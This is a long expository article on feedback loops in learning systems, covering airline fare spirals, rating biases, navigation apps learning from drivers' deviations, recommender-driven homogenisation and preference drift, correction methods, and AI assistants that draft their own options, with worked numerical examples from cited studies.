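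Li, Luo and Zhang (2023), in *Dynamic Selection in Algorithmic Decision-making*, call the additional error self-fulfilling bias. They study a contextual bandit, a program that receives some facts about each visitor, picks one of several actions, and observes only the result of that action. The program uses its estimate to choose who sees the banner, then updates the estimate from those people's responses, so several different estimates may each reproduce themselves. In one of their simulations, the true value was 15, and most runs ended near either 2 or 10. An ordinary regression on unselected visitors would have given 17, so the error from the original confounding was small until the program began to act on its estimates.

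The proposed correction uses an instrumental variable, which changes the visitor characteristics the program sees but is unconnected to the hidden cause. In the example, this might be an advertising campaign that brought in older visitors for reasons unrelated to consumers' mood. With a suitable instrument, the estimates converge to the true values. Finding one is usually the hard part, but a service that can randomize its own menus may not need one.

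### Airline fares

Airlines ran into a loop of this kind when they used past sales to decide how many cheap tickets to offer. An airline typically holds back some seats for full-fare passengers, and the number held back is called the protection level. Littlewood's rule, a standard way to set this level, compares the cheap fare now with the chance of a full fare later. If the cheap fare is 70% of the full fare, the airline should hold back another seat only if it has at least a 70% chance of selling that seat at full price.

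The rule treats full-fare demand as a fixed quantity that the airline can estimate from sales. But some passengers would pay full fare but buy a cheap ticket if one is available. Suppose a plane has 100 seats and 100 customers, of whom 40 buy only full-fare tickets and 60 are flexible. If the airline holds back 90 seats for full fare, ten flexible customers get cheap tickets and the other 90 pay full fare. If it holds back 70, it sells 70 at full fare. Holding back any number of seats from 40 to 100 appears to be exactly right, because the airline sells that many at full fare.

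Demand varies from flight to flight, so under the rule the airline holds back slightly fewer seats than it sold at full fare on average. This puts more cheap tickets on sale, full-fare sales fall, and the airline lowers its estimate again. The decline stops when all 60 flexible customers are flying on cheap tickets. By then revenue has fallen from the equivalent of 100 full fares to 82, and the sales record does not show that anything is wrong.

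Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) analysed this process, which some people in the industry already knew about, in *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*. In their numerical example, about 50 customers want only cheap tickets, 50 are flexible and 50 buy only full-fare tickets, and they arrive in that order for a plane with 100 seats. The airline wrongly believes that there are 75 customers of each inflexible type and no flexible ones. Its best choice is to hold back 95 seats for full-fare customers, which would earn the equivalent of about 96 full fares. If it simply acted on its wrong beliefs, it would hold back 70 seats and earn about 91.

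When the simulated airline instead updated its protection level from recorded sales, the level fell over the course of 2,000 flights to the worst possible value, with no seats held back. The airline then earned only about 71, so learning from data cost it far more than the original mistake had. Part of the problem here is that the airline can't sell more full-fare tickets than it has seats left, so when all the protected seats sell, recorded sales don't show that it could have sold more. But Kleywegt and colleagues explain that the level can spiral down even if the airline also counts the customers it turned away. The later journal version by Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt (2006), also called *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, gives conditions under which this happens.

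Passengers take the cheap ticket because it is cheap, so no endorsement effect is involved. Like the film service, the airline wrongly treats demand as independent of the menu it has composed. As recently as 2025, *Revenue Optimization with Price-Sensitive and Interdependent Demand* listed the spiral among the harmful effects of models that assume independent demand for each fare.

Other pricing errors can instead keep a firm switching between prices. Dai and colleagues describe a firm that underestimates how sensitive its customers are to price and is unsure whether demand is high or low. At the high price, it sells less than either of its models predicts, which supports the low-demand model and therefore the low price. At the low price, it sells more than either predicts, which supports the high-demand model and therefore the high price. The firm may go back and forth indefinitely, even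 though its customers never change.

### Why the top item can lose in ratings

When a service learns from ratings, a recommendation can also produce evidence against itself. Schmit and Riquelme (2018), in *Human Interaction with Recommendation Systems*, studied users who combine a displayed score with private knowledge of their tastes. Each item has a quality that is the same for everyone. An item is worth 1 more to a user if it has something she especially wants, and she knows which items do. She picks the item with the highest total of displayed score and private bonus, then honestly rates what she got. The displayed score is the item's average rating.

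Suppose there are ten items, each user has a 10% chance of especially wanting any given one, and the displayed scores differ by less than 1. The top-ranked item gets the 10% of users who especially want it and the 35% (0.9¹⁰) who don't especially want any of the ten. The private bonus averages 0.10 / 0.45 = 0.22 across these users. Every other item gets only users who especially want it, so its average bonus is 1.

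The top item therefore suffers a handicap of 0.78 in its average rating. If it is truly better than the second item by 0.6, it will still fall behind. The second item then moves to the top and begins to collect lukewarm users itself. Schmit and Riquelme prove that the best item can't keep the top place if its lead in quality over the second-best is smaller than

(1 − *p*)^*K* / [(1 − *p*)^*K* + *p*]

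where *K* is the number of items and *p* is the chance that a user especially wants a given item. With 100 items and a chance of 1 in 50, the limit is still above 0.86. Some fixed share of users will keep getting an item that suits them less well than another, however many ratings the service collects. The result also applies to Thompson sampling and other methods that balance trying new things against using what they know, as long as their scores converge to the average rating.

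The same users would mislead a service in the opposite direction if it learned from picks. In the example with ten items, 45% of users pick the top item and 9% pick the second. If the two items are equally good, a count of picks makes the top one look five times as popular, while the average ratings make it look worse by 0.78. A service that switched from clicks to ratings to escape the endorsement effect might replace a bias toward the top item with a bias against it.

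People probably rate the top item less harshly than this, because their ratings also move towards the score they have seen, as in the laboratory studies by Adomavicius and colleagues. This would offset some of the handicap, but there is no reason for the two errors to cancel exactly.

The proof covers only private bonuses that are either 0 or 1, so Schmit and Riquelme ran simulations with four kinds of preference, including bonuses that followed a bell curve. In each case, losses grew steadily when the service used ordinary averages, and were much smaller when it had ratings with the private bonus removed. They also tested how well a recommender learned from the choices of users who had received perfect recommendations. When trained on those users' ordinary ratings, it did little better than offering no recommendations. A recommender trained on randomly assigned items did much better.

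They suggest that instead of asking for a rating, the service could ask how an item compared with what the user expected. Suppose a waterfront hotel has a displayed score of 3 but a true quality of 3.5. A traveller who especially wants to be on the waterfront expects 4, gets 4.5, and reports that it was 0.5 better than expected. The service adds this to its displayed score and gets 3.5. Her liking for the waterfront cancels out because it raised her expectation and her experience equally.

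In Schmit and Riquelme's model, correcting the ratings in this way is enough for the service to learn about every item, because users' tastes differ and some users will try each item without encouragement. They did not test the question on real people, who may misremember what they expected. The question also can't help a service that records only clicks or viewing time, because neither shows what the user expected.

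## When users follow recommendations so closely that choices teach nothing

Schmit and Riquelme's service can keep learning about every item because some users always follow their own tastes. If everyone takes the recommendation, the log contains no such choices. A wrong estimate can then persist even if the data are unbiased, because users would have made the same choices if the estimate had been right.

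Komiyama and Noda (2021) study this problem in *Deviation-Based Learning*, using navigation apps as an example. An app such as Google Maps or Waze has live traffic data. Local drivers don't, but they may know of hazards missing from the app's data, such as a blind bend or a risk of falling rocks. A dangerous road is often empty because locals avoid it, so an app that uses only traffic data will recommend it. Ratings don't help much because drivers seldom review roads, and waiting for an accident to reveal the danger is undesirable. But if local drivers keep refusing the empty road, the app can infer that something is wrong with it, a process Komiyama and Noda call deviation-based learning.

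Recorded trips can correct a map. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) describes a road in Nottingham that the map data marked as private because of a gate, although the gate was never closed. The alternative was long and narrow. A program trained on people's trips learned that they preferred the gated road.

### Why a sensible driver always follows

In the model, a driver chooses between her usual road, with a payoff of zero, and a bypass:

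payoff of the bypass = *x* × θ + *z*

Here θ is a fixed number between −1 and 1 that describes the roads. Drivers know it, and the app has to learn it. The context *x* describes the trip and is known to both the driver and the app. Only the app can see the current traffic, *z*. Both *x* and *z* vary from trip to trip, following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The app observes whether the driver takes its advice, but never the payoff.

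The app keeps a lower and an upper limit for θ and uses the midpoint, *m*, as its best guess. It recommends the bypass if *x* × *m* + *z* is above zero. Komiyama and Noda call this the straightforward policy.

Suppose *x* is 1 and the app has established that θ is between 0 and 0.6, so its guess is 0.3. The true value is 0.1. The app recommends the bypass whenever *z* is above −0.3. The driver can't see *z*, but she knows the rule. When the app recommends the bypass, *z* averages 0.62, so the bypass is worth 0.1 + 0.62 = 0.72 to her and she takes it. When the app recommends her usual road, *z* averages −1.00, so the bypass is worth −0.90 and she stays where she is.

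She would refuse a recommended bypass only if θ were below −0.62, and take one against advice only if θ were above 1.00. The app has already ruled out both ranges, so it can predict her choice with certainty and learns nothing from it.

Following the app's advice is the best she can do, but she still loses something because of its error. On about 8% of such trips, *z* is between −0.3 and −0.1. The app then recommends the bypass and she always takes it, although her usual road is better.

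Economists have studied a similar problem in crowds. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) defines an information cascade as a situation in which a person's best action doesn't depend on their private information. If Carol sees Ann and Bob both adopt a product, she may adopt it regardless of her own evidence, so people who watch her learn nothing about that evidence.

### How quickly learning stalls

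A choice can teach the app something only if the trip depends heavily on θ, meaning *x* is far from zero. In the simplest case, the app's guess is 0, so its recommendation shows only whether *z* is positive or negative. The average size of *z* is 0.8 either way. A driver will overrule the app only if *x* × θ has the opposite sign to *z* and is larger than 0.8 in size.

| App's range for θ | Size of *x* needed | Share of trips that can teach anything |
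|---|---|---|
| −0.8 to 0.8 | 1 | 1 in 3 |
| −0.4 to 0.4 | 2 | 1 in 22 |
| −0.2 to 0.2 | 4 | 1 in 15,000 |
| −0.1 to 0.1 | 8 | 1 in 700 trillion |

Komiyama and Noda prove that the number of users needed for the next improvement grows exponentially as the app becomes more accurate. The average loss per user is small by then. It is proportional to the square of the error, because a smaller error makes wrong recommendations rarer and less harmful. But the average loss stops shrinking, so the total loss grows almost in proportion to the number of users.

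Komiyama and Noda note that the stall may not happen if extreme trips are much more common than they are under a bell curve.

The paper proves that a driver's refusal of a recommendation at least halves the range for θ, while an acceptance always narrows it by less than half. In its simulations of the straightforward policy, the app learned from acceptances more often than from refusals, but it got more of its information from refusals.

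### Admitting that the options look equal

Their remedy is a third message. If the app's estimate for the bypass is within some margin of zero, the app tells the driver it is "on the fence" and leaves the choice to her.

For the same driver and a margin of 0.15, the app sends the new message when *z* is between −0.45 and −0.15, which is on 11% of such trips. The driver can infer that *z* is about −0.3, so the bypass is worth about −0.2 to her and she stays on her usual road. If θ had been above 0.3, she would have taken the bypass. The app learns from her choice that θ is below 0.3, which halves the range of possible values. The app's new guess for θ is 0.15, and a plain recommendation based on it would be wrong on 2% of these trips instead of 8%.

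The message works because it gives the driver a fairly precise idea of the traffic when the app can't tell from its own estimate which road is better. She can then choose using what she knows about the roads. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) gives another reason for staying silent in selected cases, which is that people then have to decide actively, and this may reduce distortions where they know better than the algorithm.

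A smaller margin makes each answer more informative but the message rarer. Komiyama and Noda set the margin in proportion to the width of the range, *w*. The chance of sending the message is then proportional to *w*, so the app needs something like 1/*w* users to get a useful answer. Each of them loses an amount proportional to *w*², so their combined loss is proportional to *w*. Each useful answer cuts *w* by at least a sixth, so these combined losses shrink at least as fast as 1, 5/6, 25/36 and so on, a series that adds up to 6. The total loss therefore stays below a fixed limit however many people use the app.

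### Two policies that keep to two messages

An app can also try to learn more by changing what its two messages mean. Komiyama and Noda examine two ways to do this.

The myopic policy chooses the rule that is best for the current driver. While the app knows little about θ, the best rule is to report only which road is better given the traffic. As the range of possible θ values narrows, the myopic policy turns into the straightforward policy, so learning stalls in the same way. Drivers would also have to keep track of a message whose meaning gradually changes.

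The other policy explores first and uses what it learned later. For the driver in the example, it would recommend the bypass only if *z* were above 0.97. On the other 83% of trips it would recommend her usual road, and she would infer that *z* was −0.3 on average. Her choice would then show whether θ was above or below 0.3, as with the third message. But she would stay on her usual road on many trips when the bypass was clear. With θ at 0.1, she would take the worse road on 37% of trips. The app also needs to know how traffic varies and how many users it will have, and drivers who notice that it is using them to learn may leave.

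Komiyama and Noda simulated 10,000 users, 5,000 times over. Loss is the payoff that users missed by not always taking the better road:

| Policy | Average total loss | Growth with more users |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward | 11.82 | Almost proportional |
| Myopic | 12.37 | Almost proportional |
| Explore first | 3.23 | At most logarithmic |
| Third message | 0.127 | Bounded |

The third message reduced the loss by 99% compared with the straightforward policy. Most of the gain came from faster learning, although users also did somewhat better at any given level of accuracy. Exploring first narrows the range faster, but even drivers who would clearly do better on one road don't get useful advice.

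The 99% is a share of a small number. Under the same assumptions, drivers with no app would lose about 2,600 in total, and the straightforward policy already avoids more than 99% of that loss. The third message matters most when a service has very many users or when small errors have serious consequences.

A third message isn't always necessary. In *No-Regret Bayesian Recommendation to Homogeneous Users*, Feng, Tang and Xu (2022) study a platform that knows how good each video is but not what its viewers want. It tries to get them to watch, and searches for the weakest videos they will still accept on its recommendation. Feng, Tang and Xu prove that extra messages would not improve the rate at which losses grow. The platform deliberately works near the point where viewers would stop following its recommendations, so their choices stay informative. An app that recommends whatever looks best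 has no reason to work near that point.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with expertise

Komiyama and Noda assume that drivers know θ, or at least that the app can identify those who do, such as residents who drive often. In practice, even people who know the roads deviate from recommendations for other reasons.

Samson and Sumi (2019), in *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers*, recorded 65 trips by 17 drivers, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, and counted 153 deviations. Some drivers avoided narrow or badly lit roads, a preference that would be useful for an app to learn. Others turned off because a car park was full. On 28 of the trips, drivers set out on their regular route. One man left Waze running on his usual route because he believed the app would learn it, but months later it still didn't suggest that route first.

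Professionals can also overrule an algorithm without knowing better. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of their overrides were no better than random. A program that learned from those overrides would mostly learn noise.

Sorting refusals by their reasons can help. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2021) reports that packers in Alibaba's warehouses departed from the algorithm's instructions for 5.8% of packages, in some cases because they had better information. In a field experiment, a new algorithm that accounted for these deviations reduced how often packers switched to a larger box, from 29.5% to 23.8% of the packages it targeted, and cut packing time by 4.5%.

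All of this requires a record of what the system recommended. Amazon released thousands of its drivers' delivery routes for a research competition, but not the computed routes that the drivers had started from. *An inverse mixed-integer optimization framework for learning interpretable models* (2026) finds that drivers in these data strongly tend to group their stops by zone. The grouping may not reflect the drivers' own preference, because *Constrained Local Search for Last-Mile Routing* (2021) suggests that the large-scale pattern of the routes probably comes from Amazon's algorithms and the local adjustments from the drivers.

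### Drivers who make mistakes

The model also assumes that drivers never make mistakes, and the app relies heavily on this because its range for θ can only shrink. If the driver in the example takes the bypass by mistake after an on-the-fence message, the app rules out values of θ up to 0.3. That excludes the true value of 0.1, and no later choice can bring it back.

Drivers are most likely to make such mistakes when the options are almost equally good, which is when the app sends the message. If drivers chose according to the logit model, 45% of them would take the worse road when the difference was 0.2. The app would need nearly 400 choices to distinguish 45% from an even split with the usual confidence. The third message would probably still help, but the app would have to treat each choice as weak evidence and would learn much more slowly than in the simulation.

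People may also weigh advice differently than the drivers in the model do. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* proposes that they give an algorithm's prediction the same weight whether or not they have useful information of their own. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes a working paper by Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors, which reports that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight compared with their own. Users who underweight advice this way would refuse it more often, so learning might not stall as early. But an app that assumed they were weighing its advice correctly would infer from their refusals that its map had large errors.

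Drivers must also know the rule behind each message, including the app's current guess and margin, or they can't work out what the message implies about traffic. Disclosing the rule might help if drivers believe it. In the model they have good reason to, because the app has the same objective as they do. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, consider an algorithm designed to steer a person who knows this and responds strategically. In every equilibrium of their model, the algorithm conveys only coarse information, an interval that contains the ideal decision.

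Komiyama and Noda's model has two options and one unknown number. They expect their main conclusions to hold with several unknowns, although the app would then have to approximate its best guess. A film service might apply the idea by leaving off the "top pick" badge when its leading scores are nearly equal.

### Acceptance rate as a measure of quality

Komiyama and Noda warn against judging a recommender's performance by how often people follow its recommendations. Companies can also measure this rate for suggested code or text. In the example above, the driver follows every recommendation whether the app's guess is 0.3 or 0.15, although the first guess produces four times as many wrong recommendations.

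The rate can also change while the quality of the advice stays the same. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, asked 455 people to make eight financial decisions with an AI adviser. Each problem had two good answers, and the adviser only ever recommended one of those. For some participants it always gave advice. For others it withheld advice on two of the earlier problems, chosen at random. On the last two problems everybody got advice that differed from their own first answer, and this is how often they switched to it:

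| | Adviser always gave advice | Adviser sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Others | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between the groups (p = 0.016), although the fall among the others could be due to chance. Someone who had already chosen one good answer lost nothing by refusing the other, so a low acceptance rate doesn't mean people were making bad decisions. The experiment also doesn't test whether a third message makes choices more informative, because the adviser's silence didn't depend on how close the options were. But a company that looked only at acceptance rates would have rated the same advice very differently depending on who received it and whether the adviser had sometimes stayed silent.

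Testing a program against people's past choices raises a similar problem. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* reports that its new program predicted the exact route people drove about 50% of the time, compared with 43% for a hand-tuned baseline. The trips came from people who had navigation switched on, so some drivers may have just been following the app. A more informative test would count only trips where the driver left the suggested route, or where the app had rated two routes about equally and recommended neither.

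## What repeated retraining does to estimates and to tastes

Testing a program on past choices has another weakness. If people made those choices with the help of a recommender, the test favours programs that resemble that recommender. Chaney and colleagues warn that this affects some widely used research data. MovieLens recommends films by finding patterns in members' ratings, so its public datasets probably favour other programs that do the same. They argue this from how such services work and don't measure the size of the advantage. They use simulations to measure how users' behaviour changes when a service retrains many times on its own log.

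### Retraining on simulated users

The simulations have 100 users and add ten new items each round. Each user picks one item per round and never picks the same item twice. On average, users already know about 98% of an item's utility, and they multiply the part they know by a factor that shrinks further down the ranking. A user will pick the tenth item over the top one only if it appeals to her about six times as much. The factor imitates the overall effect of rank on clicks, so it does not separate exposure from endorsement.

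Chaney and colleagues compared four kinds of recommender. One ranks items by popularity, one matches items' tags to the user's past picks, and one recommends what the user's friends picked. The fourth uses matrix factorization, which learns a short list of numbers for each user and each item and scores an item by how well the two lists match. They added two benchmarks, a random order and an ideal recommender that has access to everyone's true utilities. In one version of the simulation, each recommender trained once, after 50 rounds. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the remaining 90.

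The researchers used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users' behaviour was. The index is the number of items both users have picked divided by the number that at least one of them has picked. If two users have ten picks each and share two, the index is 2/18, or 0.11. People with similar tastes should share some picks anyway, so the researchers subtracted the index that the same pair would have had under ideal recommendations.

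After a single training, users' picks became slightly too similar and then returned to the ideal level. With repeated retraining, every recommender except the random one made users' picks more alike than their tastes justified, and the excess kept growing without a matching gain in utility. This held both for pairs of users the recommender had rated as similar and for pairs chosen at random. Users whose picks had become most like someone else's also tended to get less utility. That correlation doesn't establish that similarity caused the loss, because a recommender may both serve people with unusual tastes badly and group them with others.

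Feedback loops may not be the only reason recommendations become more alike. Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, ran two copies of a matrix factorization program. One learned from users' responses to its own recommendations, and the other from responses to randomly chosen items. Both then recommended the items they scored highest. In a simulated environment based on MovieLens ratings, the copy that learned from its own recommendations gave users more similar recommendations, as expected if the loop were to blame. But in the environment of Chaney and colleagues, the copy that learned from random items gave users more similar recommendations. A program that describes people with only a few numbers may treat different people as the same even when its data are unbiased.

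### Simulations that start from real purchases

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* simulates future choices from real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and listening by 366 users of the music site Last.fm. The researchers trained eight recommenders on the first six months of data, then simulated 24 months of choices, retraining the recommenders every month. Simulated users made as many choices each day as the real people had. The adoption rate, the share of choices that users made from a list of 20 recommendations rather than on their own, was set to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100%.

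On Amazon, higher adoption concentrated purchases on fewer products. The study measures this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all products sell equally and approaches 1 if a few take nearly all the sales. With the most concentrating recommender, the coefficient rose from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. In one example with that recommender, raising adoption from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. Three of the eight recommenders more than doubled the average Jaccard index between customers. On Last.fm, the largest increase in the index was about 15%, and one recommender slightly reduced it.

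The Amazon simulations are therefore consistent with Chaney and colleagues' finding that recommenders can make people's behaviour more alike, while the Last.fm ones suggest that the effect may be small when a catalogue is large and users overlap little. However, this study compares recommendations with people choosing for themselves, whereas Chaney and colleagues compare them with ideal recommendations. It also doesn't measure utility, so it doesn't show whether the customers were worse off.

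When the researchers followed users over time, each person's consumption became less evenly spread at every adoption rate. They conclude that the feedback loop steadily narrows what individuals consume. Comparing adoption rates at the end of the 24 months roughly produced the paradox in the title, that recommenders seem to make each person's consumption more varied and the whole population's less so. The researchers conclude that this apparent gain in individual variety is an illusion.

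This conclusion seems too strong, because the adoption rates include zero, and a recommender can't narrow anyone's consumption if nobody takes its recommendations. The simulated users also have a feedback loop of their own, because when they choose for themselves, 40% of the options are things they have often chosen before and another 40% are currently popular.

The measure of individual variety is also a little odd because it covers only items the person has consumed. A listener who plays two artists ten times each has a Gini coefficient of 0, the most varied score possible. One who plays one artist 11 times and nine others once each has a coefficient of 0.45, although she has heard five times as many artists.

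### Ratings that follow the displayed score

Neither set of simulations includes preference pollution. Adomavicius and colleagues reported an average effect of 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed prediction, which allows a rough calculation of what preference pollution would do over many rounds.

Suppose a service overestimates by one star how much a group of users will like a film. The users see the prediction and rate the film 0.35 stars too high. If the service learns only from the latest ratings, its next prediction is 0.35 stars too high, and the one after that 0.12. If it averages all the ratings so far, with the same number in each round, the error is still 0.09 stars after ten rounds.

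So the bias slows learning without stopping it, because people move only part of the way towards the displayed score. The error lasts longer when the displayed score adds to a film's utility, because this effect is added to the true preference each time. The calculation assumes that people keep watching and rating the film. They probably will if the service overestimates it, but a film that the service underestimates may disappear from menus before enough ratings arrive to correct the mistake.

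### When tastes move towards the menu

So far tastes have stayed fixed while the estimates changed. Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, let the user's interests change as well. In their simulation, interest in an item is a number that sets the chance of a click through the logit formula. A click raises this number by a small amount, and seeing the item without clicking lowers it by the same amount.

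A user with an interest of 1 clicks 73% of the time, so her interest usually rises, while at −1 she clicks 27% of the time and it usually falls. Small initial leanings therefore tend to grow. Jiang and colleagues prove under fairly mild conditions that if the service keeps showing an item, interest in it eventually moves arbitrarily far from where it began. The size of the step can vary between items and can be negative, as it might be for a song people tire of. In a simulation with 100 items and five on each menu, Thompson sampling soon concentrated on the five items whose clicks reinforced interest most.

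Jiang and colleagues argue that a recommender will usually push a user's interests to extremes fastest when it knows those interests exactly and always shows the top items. Random exploration tends to slow the process, but it can also speed it up by helping the recommender find the items that reinforce interest most. Even completely random menus eventually lead to extremes if the catalogue is fixed. A steady supply of new items can prevent this if the recommender also limits how often it shows each one.

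In *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues (2021) found similar behaviour in a model of matrix factorization. They assume that a user likes items with positive scores more often than the program predicts, and items with negative scores less often. The gap depends on how easily the user is influenced, and shrinks when the score is already extreme. For example, the program predicts a 73% chance that a moderately sensitive user will like an item with a score of 1, but the true chance is 85%. If the program raises the score to fit, it predicts 85%, and the true chance rises to 86%. Kalimeris and colleagues prove that the program's expected updates keep making its profile of the user more extreme, unless the profile starts out completely neutral.

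They also report a real experiment on a large video recommender at Facebook, in which showing people less potentially objectionable content increased engagement by up to 2%. This is evidence that the remedy can benefit the company, but it does not show that people's tastes had drifted towards such content.

### Exploration and long-run tastes

In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) report that how much a service experiments can determine where users' tastes end up. In their model, each recommendation moves the user's taste slightly towards the recommended item. These shifts shrink over time because established preferences are harder to change. The recommender treats tastes as fixed and picks items with probabilities that depend on its estimates and on a number *a*. When *a* is zero, it recommends at random, and when *a* is large, it nearly always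 recommends its best guess.

A simplified version has only two kinds of film. A subscriber's liking is 0.6 for crime films and 0.4 for documentaries, and the service estimates this correctly. Her taste for crime grows if the service shows crime films more than 60% of the time, and shrinks if it shows them less often:

| *a* | Initial chance of showing a crime film | Long-run liking for crime films |
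|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 | 55% | 0.50 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.93 |
| 4 | 69% | 0.98 |

Lankireddy and colleagues prove that if *a* is small enough, tastes can settle at only one point, whatever people liked at first. In this example the limit is 2. Above that, the starting point matters, and a subscriber who began with a liking of 0.4 would end up at 0.07 when *a* is 3. Users can then end up devoted to different genres, a pattern people call a filter bubble.

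More exploration doesn't preserve her original taste either. In the first two rows, it replaces her taste with the catalogue average. In every row, the program's estimate is right in the long run, although the program never modelled the change.

A program's wrong estimate of a user's tastes can become accurate if its recommendations change those tastes. In one simulation, the program had very similar descriptions of two users, one of whom made only 2% of the visits. It had too little data to tell them apart, so it gave them similar recommendations. When the less frequent visitor made 49% of the visits instead, the program learned to distinguish the two users, and they developed different tastes.

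These results follow from the assumption that people come to like whatever they see often. The model leaves out boredom and any pull back towards a user's original taste. Jiang and colleagues and Kalimeris and colleagues assume that tastes respond in other ways, but they don't measure the response either. Their theorems and simulations show what would happen if tastes moved in these ways, but not how much real tastes move.

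### Why choice logs may not reveal a change of taste

The formula of Kalimeris and colleagues would also fit a user whose taste had not changed but who trusted the scores the service displayed. In both cases, the program would raise the scores of items it already scored highly.

Suppose a service shows a subscriber the same kind of menu for three months, a crime film labelled "top pick" beside an unlabelled documentary. Her picks of the crime film rise from 50% to 62% and then 73%. A logit model can explain this in two ways:

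| Month | Share picking crime | If her taste changed: crime film's lead in utility / pull of the label | If her trust grew: crime film's lead in utility / pull of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| 2 | 62% | 0.5 / 0 | 0 / 0.5 |
| 3 | 73% | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

Both accounts fit the log perfectly, and so does any mixture of them. Without the label, she would now pick the crime film 73% of the time if her taste had changed and 50% of the time if it hadn't. The log contains no such choices because the label is always on the crime film.

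Some unlabelled menus in the third month would measure her current taste. To establish that her taste had changed, the service would also need unlabelled menus from the first month. She might have liked crime films all along and initially avoided them because she distrusted the label. Even a change in her unlabelled choices could mean she had discovered an existing taste rather than acquired a new one.

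### Recovering original tastes from one snapshot

Sinha and colleagues have tried to remove the effect of the loop without any such comparison. They use a single table of ratings, with no record of when people gave them or what the service recommended. They subtract each user's average rating and put all items on the same scale. Then they use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to split the table into separate patterns of taste, each with its own strength. They shrink each pattern by inverting their formula for the effect of feedback, then recombine the patterns into a new table.

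The method requires the feedback to be weak enough to converge. It also assumes that the recommender works by finding similar items, that recommendations leave each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings roughly unchanged, and that a single number, α, describes how often people follow recommendations.

α cannot be read from the snapshot, and the estimate of people's original tastes depends heavily on it. Suppose two patterns have observed strengths of 0.67 and 4.74. If α is 1, their original strengths were 0.5 and 0.9, so the second was 1.8 times as strong as the first. If α is 0.5, it was 2.2 times as strong. If nobody followed the recommendations (α = 0), the observed strengths are the original ones, and the ratio is 7.1. Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 for all the real datasets because this separates recommended ratings from the others most clearly.

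In simulations with 1,000 users and 100 items, the method was good at identifying which ratings had come from recommendations. With real ratings, nobody knows the original tastes, so Sinha and colleagues could only check whether the results were plausible. In one check, the first season appeared more affected by recommendations than the second for 31 of 40 television series on Netflix. This makes sense if people who enjoyed the first season keep watching without a recommendation, but the evidence is indirect.

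The method allows for an endorsement effect, since recommendations can change the ratings themselves as well as which items get rated. However, it cannot separate that effect from exposure. If someone found a film through a recommendation and loved it, the method may attribute part of her rating to the recommender. It also assumes one fixed set of true ratings, so it cannot represent a change in taste.

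### Adjusting at every retraining

Krauth and colleagues use the service's own records instead. In their model, past ratings affect the next recommendation only through the program's current estimate. If the service knows how likely each recommendation was under that estimate, it can use propensity weighting, though the propensities change at every retraining.

Ordinary weighting breaks down if the service never recommends the same item to someone twice, because the propensity of anything she has already seen is zero. Krauth and colleagues get around this by using her response from the round in which she did see it. Suppose a service recommends ten films to one user, one at a time, and has reached round five. This is how much a rating from round two counts, relative to a rating under random recommendations:

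| Chance that the service would recommend the film in round two | Ordinary propensity weight | Weight of Krauth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 1 in 9 (random choice) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 in 18 | 2 | 1.63 |

Their weights are less extreme, and they become more equal as the user rates more of the catalogue. Once she has rated all ten films, every rating has the same weight, because it no longer matters which film the service recommended first.

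The method needs every user-item pair to have some chance of appearing in at least one round. It also assumes that recommending one item doesn't affect the ratings of others in the same round, and that a user's response to a recommendation stays the same over time. The last assumption rules out drifting tastes, although Krauth and colleagues suggest adding a model of how tastes change.

All their tests were simulations. In both environments, the adjustment improved predictions for randomly chosen items, although a program that learned from random data usually did even better. In a third test, with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the adjustment reduced the average squared error from 2.00 to 1.82, compared with 1.90 for the best earlier correction. It also made users' recommendations less alike in the environment based on MovieLens. In the environment from Chaney and colleagues, where the loop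 had not caused the similarity, the adjustment made recommendations more alike, as learning from random data had.

Like other forms of propensity weighting, the adjustment deals with uneven exposure and selection, but not with endorsement. If the service displays its predicted scores, the program's estimate affects ratings directly as well as through the choice of items. The model of Krauth and colleagues does not include this direct effect. A program that learned from randomly chosen items would still inherit the error if each item were shown with its predicted score.

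## Assistants that write the options themselves

A service can correct a recommender's estimates by recommending random items from its catalogue. A language model that drafts emails, code or answers has no such catalogue, because it writes each option when it offers it. Often it offers only one draft, which the user can accept, edit or ignore.

### Options from one author

Suppose an assistant drafts replies to business emails, and 95% of its drafts are formal and 5% are blunt. A user who prefers blunt emails sees two independent drafts at a time. The two drafts differ in tone only 9.5% of the time (2 × 0.95 × 0.05), and the assistant can learn which tone she prefers only from those choices. If training on all users' choices raises the formal share to 99%, the two drafts will differ in tone only about 2% of the time.

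Language models choose words with known probabilities, so almost every reply has a propensity above zero. But a reply that the model would write once in a billion attempts will not appear in the log, and propensity weighting can't reweight a choice that never happened. *The Tail and the Judge*, a thesis on training models whose outputs go through a selection step, identifies two ways selection can fail. The candidates may include nothing worth choosing, or the judge that scores them may be wrong. Better estimates of a user's taste help only when the judge is wrong.

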